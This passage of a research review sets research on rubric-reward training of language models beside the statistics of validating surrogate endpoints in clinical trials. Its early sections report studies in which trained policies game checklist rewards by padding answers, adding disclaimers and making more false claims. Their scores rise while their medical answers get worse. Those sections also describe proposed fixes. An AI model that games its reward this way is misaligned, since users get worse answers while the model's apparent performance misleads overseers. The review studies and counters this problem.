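Asking three leading models about every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which they compute from the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and let it write ten responses to each of 300 questions. Then they measure how probable the policy finds each response with and without the rubric in view:

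gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative. It moves toward zero as the policy's output without the checklist becomes more like its output with the checklist.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and then levelled off or reversed. The training score was highest at or near the end, so it gave no reason to stop earlier.

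The same measurements suggest that training mostly taught the policy what to include. Before training, the model scored 0.75 with the panel when it was given the medical criteria as instructions. The policy trained under the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without those instructions.

The gap measures closeness to the checklist, so a developer can't use it to detect a bad checklist. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, even though the answers were getting worse in ways the rubric didn't capture.

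### A higher score for a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical policy from the strong-judge run with the model it started from. A panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The result resembles the surrogate paradox in medicine, where a treatment improves a surrogate measure but worsens the outcome that the measure stands in for.

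The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows how the ratings changed with training, on the medical test prompts and on HealthBench.

| Quality | Medical test prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
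| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

This divergence occurred under a judge that applied the rubric fairly accurately. Using the strong judge instead of the weak one still reduced the overall decline, by more than half in medicine and from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science.

How bad the result looks depends on what the judges are asked. Under the "rubric-free" instructions, judges should rate conciseness as one of five qualities, and should score a response that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That seems sensible for medical advice, but it builds in some bias against long answers.

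The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench, where these judges preferred the starting model on 57% of prompts, excluding ties. A likely reason is that responses grew less there, to 1.7 times their original length compared with 2.8 times on the medical test prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but those rubrics can't explain the milder ratings because they weren't used in the training or in the rubric-free judging.

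The results also call for caution because the researchers trained each configuration only once and all the judges are models. On a separate set of responses, the panel members matched medical and science experts about as well as the strong training judge did, so when the panel and the strong judge disagree, it isn't obvious that the panel is right. The researchers used the expert labels to check the judges, not to recalibrate them.

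### What the checklist leaves out

A rubric can reward worse answers even when it is applied well, and Mahmoud and colleagues point to the content of the criteria as an explanation. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards the presence of something, such as three named symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% rewards correctness or the absence of something undesirable. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

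Over the run, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its biggest gain, 35 points, was on safety disclaimers, which it can add to almost any medical answer. Instructions for writing rubrics can add to the imbalance. Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric-writing model to include a conciseness criterion if brevity is valued, and to classify it as optional.

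The evidence for this cause is correlational. When responses to a prompt met more presence criteria, they tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met (−0.01). This suggests that the policy added errors mainly by making more claims at about the same error rate.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly in *Eat Your Precision*. They trained the same starting model on the same medical prompts with a different judge, then had GPT-5.4 compare the resulting answers with the starting model's.

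| Reward | Preferred to the starting model | Rubric coverage | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | n/a | 22.6% | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric | 3.1% | 35.7% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 8.5% | 36.4% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 37.6% | 8,457 |
| One overall preference | 65.4% | 27.5% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 68.0% | 32.5% | 3,533 |

Raising the low weight on absence criteria had little effect, which suggests that the weight was not the whole problem. Adding criteria requiring every part to be necessary and every claim to be correct also had little effect. One possible reason is that a single yes-or-no verdict on a long answer gives the policy no credit for removing one of ten errors.

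FORK, the method that Ryu and colleagues propose, judges each sentence. Each criterion has one unit of credit, divided among the sentences that address it, so repetition earns less. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and in its simplest form the reward is

2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

A response with coverage of 0.8 and precision of 0.2 scores 0.32, whereas a plain average would give it 0.5. Padding therefore lowers the score a lot, however many checklist items the response satisfies.

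The last two rows have an advantage in this test. Both rewards covered necessity and correctness, as the final judge did, and the overall preference came from comparing each response with the starting model's, which is nearly the same as the test. This advantage probably doesn't account for a gap of more than 60 points.

### When one criterion makes up for another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to combining checklist items in a weighted sum. A policy that misses the crucial decision can then make up the points on easier items, as the response that left out the ambulance did.

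In the paper, Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics and scored on HealthBench. Its coverage of the detailed criteria for each case rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria from physicians, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of them was that the referral should not be buried in text.

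The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A response gets credit for a group only if it meets all the group's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Suppose the chest-pain rubric has one group for calling an ambulance and not waiting, and another for warning signs and causes. The response that doesn't mention an ambulance drops from 0.66 to 0.34, and the short response that says to call one stays at 0.66.

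| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Criteria grouped, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, so adding up separate criteria does seem to matter. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it. But ProRubric's policy still does far worse on the physicians' criteria than the untrained model. Its reward still adds up the groups, and its answers are about three times as long as the untrained model's. Asking the judge for one score on the whole checklist worked just as well as grouping and is simpler.

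On comparable tests, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness most in medicine (28.9 points), followed by science (11.2) and dialogue (7.1), but raised it by 16.0 points in writing. The science result is hard to interpret because one judge working without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and another preferred it in 90.3%.

Adding up scores can also favour some criteria over others of equal weight, just as adding two rewards can favour one of them. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) studies judges that give graded scores, and shows that the gap between the scores for a met and an unmet criterion can vary even when the judge tells them apart correctly. Suppose a judge scores "names three symptoms" 0.95 when it is met and 0.05 when it isn't, but scores "is tactful" 0.6 and 0.4. Naming symptoms then counts 4.5 times as much as tact. If judges are generally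 surer about concrete items, a policy will drift toward those items even though nobody chose to favour them.

### Making the checklist harder to exploit

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every response to a prompt. A stock trick, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, then earns no reward on steps that leave out the matching criterion. Because a trick can still earn reward through a near-duplicate criterion, a variant drops similar criteria together, which worked even better.

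Dropping half the criteria raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine, as graded by a stronger judge. The largest gain in medicine was 3 points, on a smaller model. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which responses differed most produced worse results than making no change.

Dropout slows the decline without stopping it. In science, the stronger judge's score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 points without dropout. The run without dropout had peaked at 67.5, so stopping it there would have helped more than dropout did. The stronger judge also graded by rubric, so these figures can't show whether dropout protects qualities that the rubric omits.

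Another approach is to have a program check every criterion that a program can settle. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. One model extracts a value from the response, such as the time on a clock, without seeing the right answer, and a program then compares this value with the right answer. A judging model handles the remaining criteria, and failing an essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero. On three sets of training data, replacing a check of the final answer alone with this method raised the average over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2.

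The researchers also tested the scoring on deliberately bad responses. Without the program, undeserved credit rose from 11.5% to 15.1% for responses that never stated a final answer, and from 18.0% to 21.2% for responses written to fool the scorer. The benchmarks mostly have definite answers, so they provide little evidence about tasks like writing a letter of condolence, where a program could check little of what matters.

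Developers can also look for loopholes in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad response that earns full marks, such as one that names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. A second model confirms the defect and a third rewrites the rubric to catch it, and this process repeats for up to seven rounds. Scoring with the repaired rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. When a model only described possible defects instead of writing a bad response, the figure was 71.7%.

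Policies trained on the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. This is encouraging because rubric training often produces long answers. But the experiments compare only finished policies, so they don't show whether quality peaks and then falls during training. The repairs also depend on a model detecting the defects.

### Are rubrics still better than a single score?

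A defender of rubrics can accept all this and still argue that a single overall score is worse. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives a statistical argument for this. When a judge compares two responses as a whole, a criterion with a tenth of the weight shifts the verdict only a tenth as much as it would if judged alone, and the verdict carries roughly a hundredth as much information about that criterion. The verdict also gives the policy no indication of which criterion decided it.

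*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, calls single scores structurally inadequate. It supports this partly with a proof that any fixed, finite set of criteria completely fails to capture some possible true reward. But the proof is about sets of criteria, so it counts against a fixed rubric at least as much as against an overall score.

The experimental support is more convincing. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), training on rubrics written by people beat training on a judge's overall scores on every benchmark. Adding criteria during training, drawn from comparisons between responses, raised the AlpacaEval win rate further, from 46.4% to 55.0%. The original rubrics improved on the starting model on every measure except AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate, which fits the worry about long answers. But when Ryu and colleagues added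 criteria during training in medicine, judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model only 10.6% of the time.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine-learning experts compared research plans from a model before and after rubric training, and preferred the later plans in 70% of their judgements. This shows that rubric training can improve work in experts' eyes, but the comparison did not include a model trained on an overall score.

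Rubrics help judges too. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) found that explicit criteria raised the accuracy of two Qwen3 judges by 6.5 and 6.7 points on RewardBench2, which tests whether a judge can pick the better response. However, the judges were comparing existing responses, and no policy had learned to exploit the criteria through training.

In medicine at least, a checklist seems to work better as guidance for one judgement of the whole answer than as a list of separate marks to add up. The results that favour an overall score also relied on a rubric, so they don't show that developers should drop it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge that gave one score received the whole checklist, and the overall preference in Ryu and colleagues' experiment was based partly on rubric coverage.

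## How a surrogate endpoint is validated

Drug developers who measure tumours instead of survival run much the same risk as AI developers who train on a rubric, because the measurement can improve while the outcome doesn't. Before relying on a surrogate endpoint (S), drug developers need evidence that a treatment's effect on S predicts its effect on the true endpoint (T). Statisticians have proposed several ways to get this evidence, and most now favour comparing results across many trials.

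### Why correlation across patients is not enough

Some patients with operable breast cancer take drugs before surgery to shrink the tumour. If no invasive cancer remains in the tissue the surgeon removes, the patient has had a pathological complete response, which is a possible surrogate for delayed relapse and death. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Drugs that produced more complete responses did not reliably delay relapse and death, even though patients who had a complete response relapsed or died at 0.44 times the rate of those who didn't.

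An invented example shows how both can be true. Half of the patients have mild disease and half have aggressive disease. 90% of the patients with mild disease and 50% of those with aggressive disease survive, whatever happens to the tumour before surgery. Without the drug, 60% of the mild group and 20% of the aggressive group have a complete response, and the drug raises both response rates by 20 percentage points.

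| | Share who respond | Survival of responders | Survival of non-responders | Survival of all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 40% | 80% | 63% | 70% |
| With the drug | 60% | 77% | 60% | 70% |

Responders survive more often because more of them have mild disease. The drug increases the number of responses by half and saves nobody.

Buyse and colleagues give two other reasons why a correlation across patients can mislead. The drug may affect survival without acting through the surrogate, for example through a toxic effect that grows with the dose. Doctors may also act on the surrogate. If patients without a complete response get more aggressive treatment after surgery, a drug that produces fewer responses can lead to the same survival as one that produces more, so even a perfect surrogate would seem to fail.

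The correlation may also concern a different quantity from the one a trial measures. *The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints*, an audit of European drug approvals, describes trials in a lung disease that measured the annual decline in patients' lung capacity. Lung capacity itself predicts death, but researchers had not shown that its annual rate of decline predicts how the disease progresses.

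### Prentice's criteria

Prentice's 1989 criteria start from the first formal definition of a surrogate. An endpoint S is a surrogate for the true endpoint T if a valid test of whether the treatment has no effect on S is also a valid test of whether it has no effect on T. A trial could then measure only S to test whether the treatment affects T.

To make this checkable, Prentice proposed conditions that later authors usually present as four. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets them out in words. With Z for the treatment a patient receives, they are:

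- P(T | Z) ≠ P(T): the treatment affects the true endpoint
- P(S | Z) ≠ P(S): the treatment affects the surrogate
- P(T | S) ≠ P(T): the surrogate predicts the true endpoint
- P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S): once S is known, the treatment tells us nothing more about T

The last condition matters most. If tumour response met it, two patients with the same response would have the same chance of survival even if one took the drug and the other didn't. Prentice was writing about the time until an event such as death, so his version concerns the risk at each moment, λ. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, give the condition as λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S), where S is the surrogate's history up to time t.

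A trial can hardly confirm this, because it would have to prove that a difference is absent. Researchers often use a weaker test. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, counts the condition as met if the treatment's effect on T becomes statistically insignificant after adjustment for S. Suppose a drug's effect on T is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.15, and adjusting for S reduces it to 0.20 with the same standard error. The adjusted effect is insignificant, so S passes. But half of the effect is still unexplained, and the 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.49 includes the original 0.40, so the data don't rule out that S explains none of it. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, conclude that the criteria can expose a poor surrogate but can never truly validate a good one.

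A bigger trial would narrow that interval, but it wouldn't correct for shared causes. In the table above, the drug has no effect on anyone's survival, yet survival is lower with the drug than without it among both responders (77% against 80%) and non-responders (60% against 63%). The drug appears to harm both groups because it changes who is in them. Half of the extra responders have mild disease, compared with three quarters of the patients who would respond without the drug and one third of those who wouldn't. Moving them from one group to the other therefore lowers the share of mild disease in both, and survival falls with it. Randomisation makes the two arms of a trial comparable as a whole, but it doesn't make the responders in one arm comparable with the responders in the other.

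This error can make a worthless surrogate look perfect. Suppose a second drug has the same effect on tumours but also prevents blood clots, which raises every patient's chance of survival by 3⅓ percentage points. Among patients who take it, 80% of responders and 63% of non-responders survive, the same rates as among patients who don't. All four conditions hold, however large the trial, even though shrinking the tumour saved nobody. A regulator who accepted tumour response as a surrogate on this evidence would then approve the first drug, which is useless.

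A marker can meet the criteria for one drug and fail them for another, so even a sound result applies only to the treatment tested. Results can also depend on how researchers define the endpoints. *Individual-level surrogacy of MRI lesions for disease severity in RRMS* tested brain lesions as a surrogate for the severity of multiple sclerosis. In one set of analyses, 3 of 13 combinations of surrogate and outcome met all four criteria, and in another, 1 of 9 did. In *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, Buyse (2011) credits Prentice with making people see the need for formal criteria, but suggests that his definition may have made them too pessimistic about finding any surrogate that qualifies.

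### How much of the effect goes through the surrogate?

A surrogate that captures most of a treatment's effect might still be useful. In 1992 Laurence Freedman and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the proportion explained:

proportion explained = (effect on T − effect on T after adjusting for S) / effect on T

If a drug's effect on T is 0.40 and adjusting for S reduces it to 0.10, the surrogate explains 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%.

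Despite its name, this measure is not a true proportion, because it can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. If the adjusted effect is −0.05, the surrogate explains 112.5% of the effect, and if it is 0.45, the surrogate explains −12.5%. In the multiple sclerosis study, the estimates ranged from −12% to 58%. *A Surrogate Measure for Time-Varying Biomarkers in Randomized Clinical Trials* applied a more general version of the measure to the amount of virus in the blood of people with HIV. The result rose from 0.18 in the second quarter of the trial to 1.12 in the sixth.

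A value above 100% can mean that the treatment also does harm by another route. It can also be chance, because the measure is very imprecise. MacCormick and colleagues note that the confidence interval is wide unless the effect on T is more than four times its standard error. It isn't narrow even at four times. If the effect is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.10, it could plausibly be anything from 0.20 to 0.60. Even if we knew the part explained by S to be exactly 0.30, the proportion could then be anywhere from 50% to 150%. With a standard error of 0.20, the upper limit is in the thousands of per cent. Most trials are designed to detect an effect, which takes far fewer patients than measuring it precisely enough to estimate this proportion well.

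The problem of shared causes also affects the proportion explained. For the drug that prevents blood clots, adjusting for tumour response reduces the effect on survival from 3⅓ points to zero. The proportion explained is therefore 100%, even though tumour response played no part in the drug's effect on survival.

### Principal stratification

In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a definition that avoids this problem. They treat every patient as having two potential results for S, one with the drug and one without, and group patients by this pair. The drug can't change a patient's pair, just as it can't change their age, so comparing treated and untreated patients within a group is fair.

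If the drug in the invented example never prevents a response, then 40% of patients would respond with or without it, 40% would not respond either way, and 20% would respond only with it. Frangakis and Rubin require causal necessity, meaning that the treatment can affect T only in patients whose S it also affects. Tumour response fails this test, though it passed all of Prentice's, because the clot-preventing drug raises survival in everyone, including the 80% of patients whose tumour response it doesn't change. *Hard, harder, hardest* adds that one would also hope to see the treatment affect T in the patients whose S it changes.

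Nobody can observe the same patient's results both with and without the drug. If someone takes the drug and responds, researchers can't tell whether that person would have responded anyway, so they have to rely on assumptions. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* discusses the same kind of grouping in another setting and points out that no real experiment could disprove some of these assumptions. The group that matters may also be very small.

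In *Statistical evaluation of surrogate endpoints*, Ensor, Lee and colleagues (2013) reviewed 88 papers on validation methods published over about a decade. They judged that causal methods such as this one may be the most appropriate in theory, but methods based on many trials had the advantage in practice because they were easier to compute and interpret.

### Comparing effects across trials

Most researchers now use a method that Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues published in 2000. Each trial counts as a single observation, and researchers check whether treatments with larger effects on S also have larger effects on T, rather than studying how the drug works inside one trial. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) calls this approach the gold standard.

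The analysis begins with a set of randomised trials that measured both endpoints. For each trial, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on S and its effect on T. Here are five invented trials, with positive numbers meaning benefit:

| Trial | Effect on S | Effect on T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.53 |

Next they fit a line through these points. Here it is

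predicted effect on T = −0.1 + 0.6 × effect on S

Finally, they report the trial-level R², which is the share of the variation in the effects on T that the line accounts for. It ranges from 0, when the effect on S does not help predict the effect on T, to 1, when it predicts it perfectly. In this example it is 0.94. The full method also produces an individual-level R², which measures how closely S and T are associated among patients after adjusting for treatment.

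Each data point is a whole trial, so randomisation still protects the comparison within it. The surrogate doesn't have to cause the outcome. MacCormick and colleagues make this point about the retina, which might reveal what a disease is doing to the brain without affecting the brain itself.

The table shows results from real trials that Buyse and colleagues discuss.

| Setting | Surrogate | True endpoint | Trials (patients) | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
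|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, drugs before surgery | Complete response | Survival without relapse or other events | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) |
| HER2-positive breast cancer, drugs after surgery | Disease-free survival | Overall survival | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, earlier analysis | Progression-free survival | Overall survival | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) |
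| Advanced colorectal cancer, later analysis | Progression-free survival | Overall survival | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) |

Complete response was strongly associated with better outcomes among individual patients, but its trial-level R² is close to zero, at 0.03. Defenders of this surrogate object that the estimate comes from only 12 trials, which compared very different treatments and mixed several types of breast cancer. These objections are reasons to doubt that the true figure is exactly 0.03, but they aren't evidence that it is high.

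The second row shows how much time a good surrogate can save. In HER2-positive breast cancer, whose cells carry too much of a growth-promoting protein, it takes about 6 years for the disease to return in or kill 20% of patients, and about 13 years for 20% to die. Using disease-free survival could roughly halve the wait for a result, but the estimate of 0.85 leaves out one trial with outlying results.

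The fall from 0.98 to 0.46 in colorectal cancer is more worrying because the surrogate had seemed almost perfect. In the earlier trials, doctors had little to offer once the cancer progressed. Later patients could go on to other effective drugs, which partly determined how long they lived. Buyse and colleagues suggest this is one reason a surrogate can weaken over time. But the later analysis also covered many more trials and patients, and the earlier figure may have been high by chance.

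### The surrogate threshold effect

Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, report two of the objections that Mitchell Gail and colleagues raised to R². The first is that there is no natural threshold for how high R² should be. The second is that, with any R² below 1, a new trial that measures only the surrogate leaves some uncertainty about the effect on T, however many patients it enrols. If the trial measured T directly, enrolling more patients could reduce that uncertainty to any desired level.

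In 2006 Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse proposed a more practical number, the surrogate threshold effect. This is the smallest effect on S from which one can predict that the effect on T will be better than zero. To find it, researchers need a prediction interval, the range in which the effect on T in a new trial will probably fall. For the five invented trials, this is about 0.2 on either side of the line. The threshold is the point at which the lower end of the interval reaches zero:

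−0.1 + 0.6 × effect on S − 0.2 = 0

effect on S = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

A drug with an effect of 0.4 on S has a predicted effect on T of 0.14, but the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.34, so the drug may have no effect on T or do slight harm. With an effect of 0.7 on S, the prediction is 0.32 and the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.52. The effect on S in a new trial is also an estimate. If the estimate is 0.6 but the true effect could plausibly be 0.4, a cautious reader wouldn't conclude that the drug has passed the threshold.

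The example also shows why R² alone is not enough. R² is high, at 0.94, but it doesn't show that two of the five trials had an effect on S below the threshold. It also doesn't show that the line doesn't pass through zero, so a drug that improves S by only 0.1 has a predicted effect on T of −0.04.

Researchers can test the predictions by leaving trials out. In *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015) hide the effect on T in each trial in turn, predict it from that trial's effect on S and the other trials, and check whether the actual estimate falls inside the predicted interval. This fairly tests whether the line works for trials like those already in the set.

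### When the trial-level method misleads

The hardest assumption to defend is that a new treatment will behave like the old ones. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* says that the method depends on untestable assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. A drug that works in a new way may have side effects that none of the earlier drugs had, in which case the line fitted to those drugs can't be relied on to predict its effect.

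*Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* (Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy, 2026) illustrates this with a deliberately silly surrogate for cancer screening trials, the share of invited people who attend. Across a set of similar trials, higher attendance would go with a larger fall in cancer deaths, so attendance would look valid. But a new programme could have excellent attendance and still save nobody because it took too long to follow up positive results.

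They also tested the method on simulated screening trials, in which the surrogate was the number of cancers found at an advanced stage. In one version, screening saved lives only by catching cancers earlier, so the surrogate was perfect. The correlation between the effects on S and T, for all types of cancer together, was only 0.61. In another, screening found some tumours earlier but those tumours killed just as many people, so the surrogate was worthless. The correlation was still 0.41.

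There are good reasons for both results. Few people in a screening trial die of the cancer in question, so the estimated effect on T depends heavily on chance. The benefit of early detection also varies between cancers. In the simulations, it cut the chance of dying from bowel cancer from 65% to 20%, but the chance of dying from liver cancer only from 95% to 85%. The worthless surrogate looked better than it was because the estimated effects on the surrogate and on T came from the same patients. If one arm of a trial happens to contain more people with advanced cancer, it will also tend to have more deaths.

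More elaborate models can separate this shared chance variation from a real link between the effects. Sasieni and colleagues correlated the estimates directly, as an earlier review of screening trials had done, so their results are mainly evidence against that simpler practice. But the more elaborate models need more data. Sofeu and Rondeau report that models which correct for estimation error often fail to reach a solution, and fewer than 60 screening trials have published results on both cancer deaths and a surrogate such as stage. Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* that no comprehensive simulation study had examined how the method performs when the surrogate is a yes-or-no result, such as whether any trace of a blood cancer remains after treatment. Companies already hope to use such surrogates to win drug approval.

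Sasieni and colleagues conclude that a surrogate needs causal reasoning behind it, supported by separate studies of each way it could fail. They also point out that by the time there are enough trials of a new kind of screening to validate a surrogate for it, there are enough to find out directly whether the screening saves lives. This kind of validation is most useful where many similar treatments have come before and more will follow, as with drugs for high blood pressure.

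### What reviewers and agencies ask for

In 2024 an international group of researchers published two checklists for trials whose main result is a surrogate. CONSORT-Surrogate covers reports of finished trials. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, cover the plans that investigators write beforehand. For a finished trial, the report should state:

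- that the main outcome is a surrogate, which outcome it replaces, and why the investigators used it
- what evidence there is that the surrogate is valid for this treatment, disease and group of patients, or that there is none
- whether the trial was large enough to show an effect on S that would predict a benefit on T
- whether it was large and long enough to reveal harms
- how the investigators plan to confirm the result on the true endpoint
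- whether participants knew before enrolling that the trial would measure a surrogate

Manyara and colleagues found no published trial report that did the last of these properly, so they adapted a passage from a trial protocol as an example.

As evidence of validity, they want the slope of the line with its confidence interval, a correlation or R², and the surrogate threshold effect or prediction intervals. They contrast blood pressure with a hormone measured in trials of a treatment for overactive parathyroid glands. Some of those trials counted a 30% fall in the hormone as success, but the investigators could cite only observational studies in which patients with very high levels died more often, which is a correlation across patients. For blood pressure, an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants found that larger reductions went with larger falls in strokes, heart failure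 and deaths. But the blood pressure trial described at the start of this report tested a procedure on the nerves of the kidneys, and evidence from drugs doesn't establish that lowering blood pressure this way prevents as many strokes.

The checklists specify what investigators should disclose. They don't set a standard that a surrogate must meet or require anyone to change a trial's design.

Agencies that decide whether a health service should pay for a drug require more. Weir and Taylor quote guidance from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which requires evidence for the link between the surrogate and the final outcome, an explanation of how the applicant quantified that link, and an analysis of the uncertainty. Under the guidance, an association across patients is not enough by itself.

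Some bodies also set numerical cut-offs, which differ. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* reports that Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) judges surrogates by their correlation without specifying whether this means r or R². The difference is large, since an r of 0.6 is an R² of only 0.36.

*A Perspective on Biomarkers, Candidates for Surrogate End Points* describes the three classes into which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts surrogates. A candidate surrogate is still under study. A "reasonably likely" surrogate is supported by strong reasoning about the disease but not by enough clinical evidence, and a validated surrogate has both. The FDA accepts reasonably likely surrogates for accelerated approval, in which later trials have to confirm the benefit. It puts complete response in breast cancer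 in this class. Buyse and colleagues call that position statistically ambiguous, because nobody has shown that the surrogate works at trial level, but tenable for doctors, who can use the response to choose a patient's next treatment.

### How many surrogates have this evidence

Since 2018 the FDA has published a table of surrogates it is prepared to accept. The table covers more than 100 combinations of disease and patient group (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints*, 2022). Joshua Wallach of Emory University and colleagues took 37 of the table's surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer and searched for published analyses that pooled clinical trials to compare effects on the surrogate with effects on a clinical outcome (*Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments*,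 2024).

The researchers found no such analyses for 22 of the 37 surrogates. For the other 15, they found 54 analyses, covering 109 pairs of a surrogate and an outcome. Only 59 of these pairs had a correlation or R². Ten of the 59 had at least one high estimate, which the researchers defined as a correlation of at least 0.85 or an R² of at least 0.72. For the other 50 pairs, the analyses gave only slopes or similar results, and about half of these pairs had at least one statistically significant result.

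The lack of a pooled analysis doesn't show that a surrogate is bad, since some of these diseases may have had too few trials to pool and the FDA may hold unpublished data. But Craven (2024) notes in *Study*, a news report on the audit, that 17 of the 22 surrogates without a pooled analysis were ones the agency accepts for traditional approval, which doesn't depend on later confirmation. Wallach told Craven that one would expect the evidence for those surrogates to exist already. In *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers* (Jordan, 2024), Wallach proposes that the FDA add a summary of the evidence to its table, or say when there is none.

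Cancer researchers have carried out far more validation studies, and the results are often poor. Manyara and colleagues cite a review in which 52% of the surrogates had a trial-level correlation with overall survival of 0.7 or less, and 23% had a correlation of at least 0.85. *Confirming Hope*, by the Federation of American Scientists, cites a review of 15 validation studies by the FDA, only one of which found a strong correlation with survival.

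*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 18 of NICE's cancer drug appraisals in England. The appraisals discussed 37 surrogates in total, and the paper recorded the best evidence they gave for each one.

| Evidence for the surrogate | Number of surrogates |
|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 11 |
| Observational studies | 7 |
| Clinical opinion | 12 |
| None | 7 |

So the appraisals included no evidence from randomised trials for 26 of the 37, even though NICE's own guidance says an association across patients is not enough.

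## How a treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome

A drug approved on a poorly supported surrogate may do nothing for patients. It may also harm them, even if it improves the surrogate endpoint (S) and patients with better values of S fare better on the true endpoint (T). Chen, Geng and Jia named this combination the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). They showed that it can occur with surrogates that meet several formal definitions, including Prentice's and the one based on principal stratification, so a drug that improves S may not improve T even when S itself improves T.

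MacCormick and colleagues list three questions that Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger:

- Might the treatment harm T by a route that doesn't pass through S?
- Might S and T go together only because something else affects both?
- Might the treatment change S in different people from those whose T depends on S?

If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", the surrogate is safer to use, but each answer is a judgement about how the treatment works.

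### Harm that bypasses the surrogate

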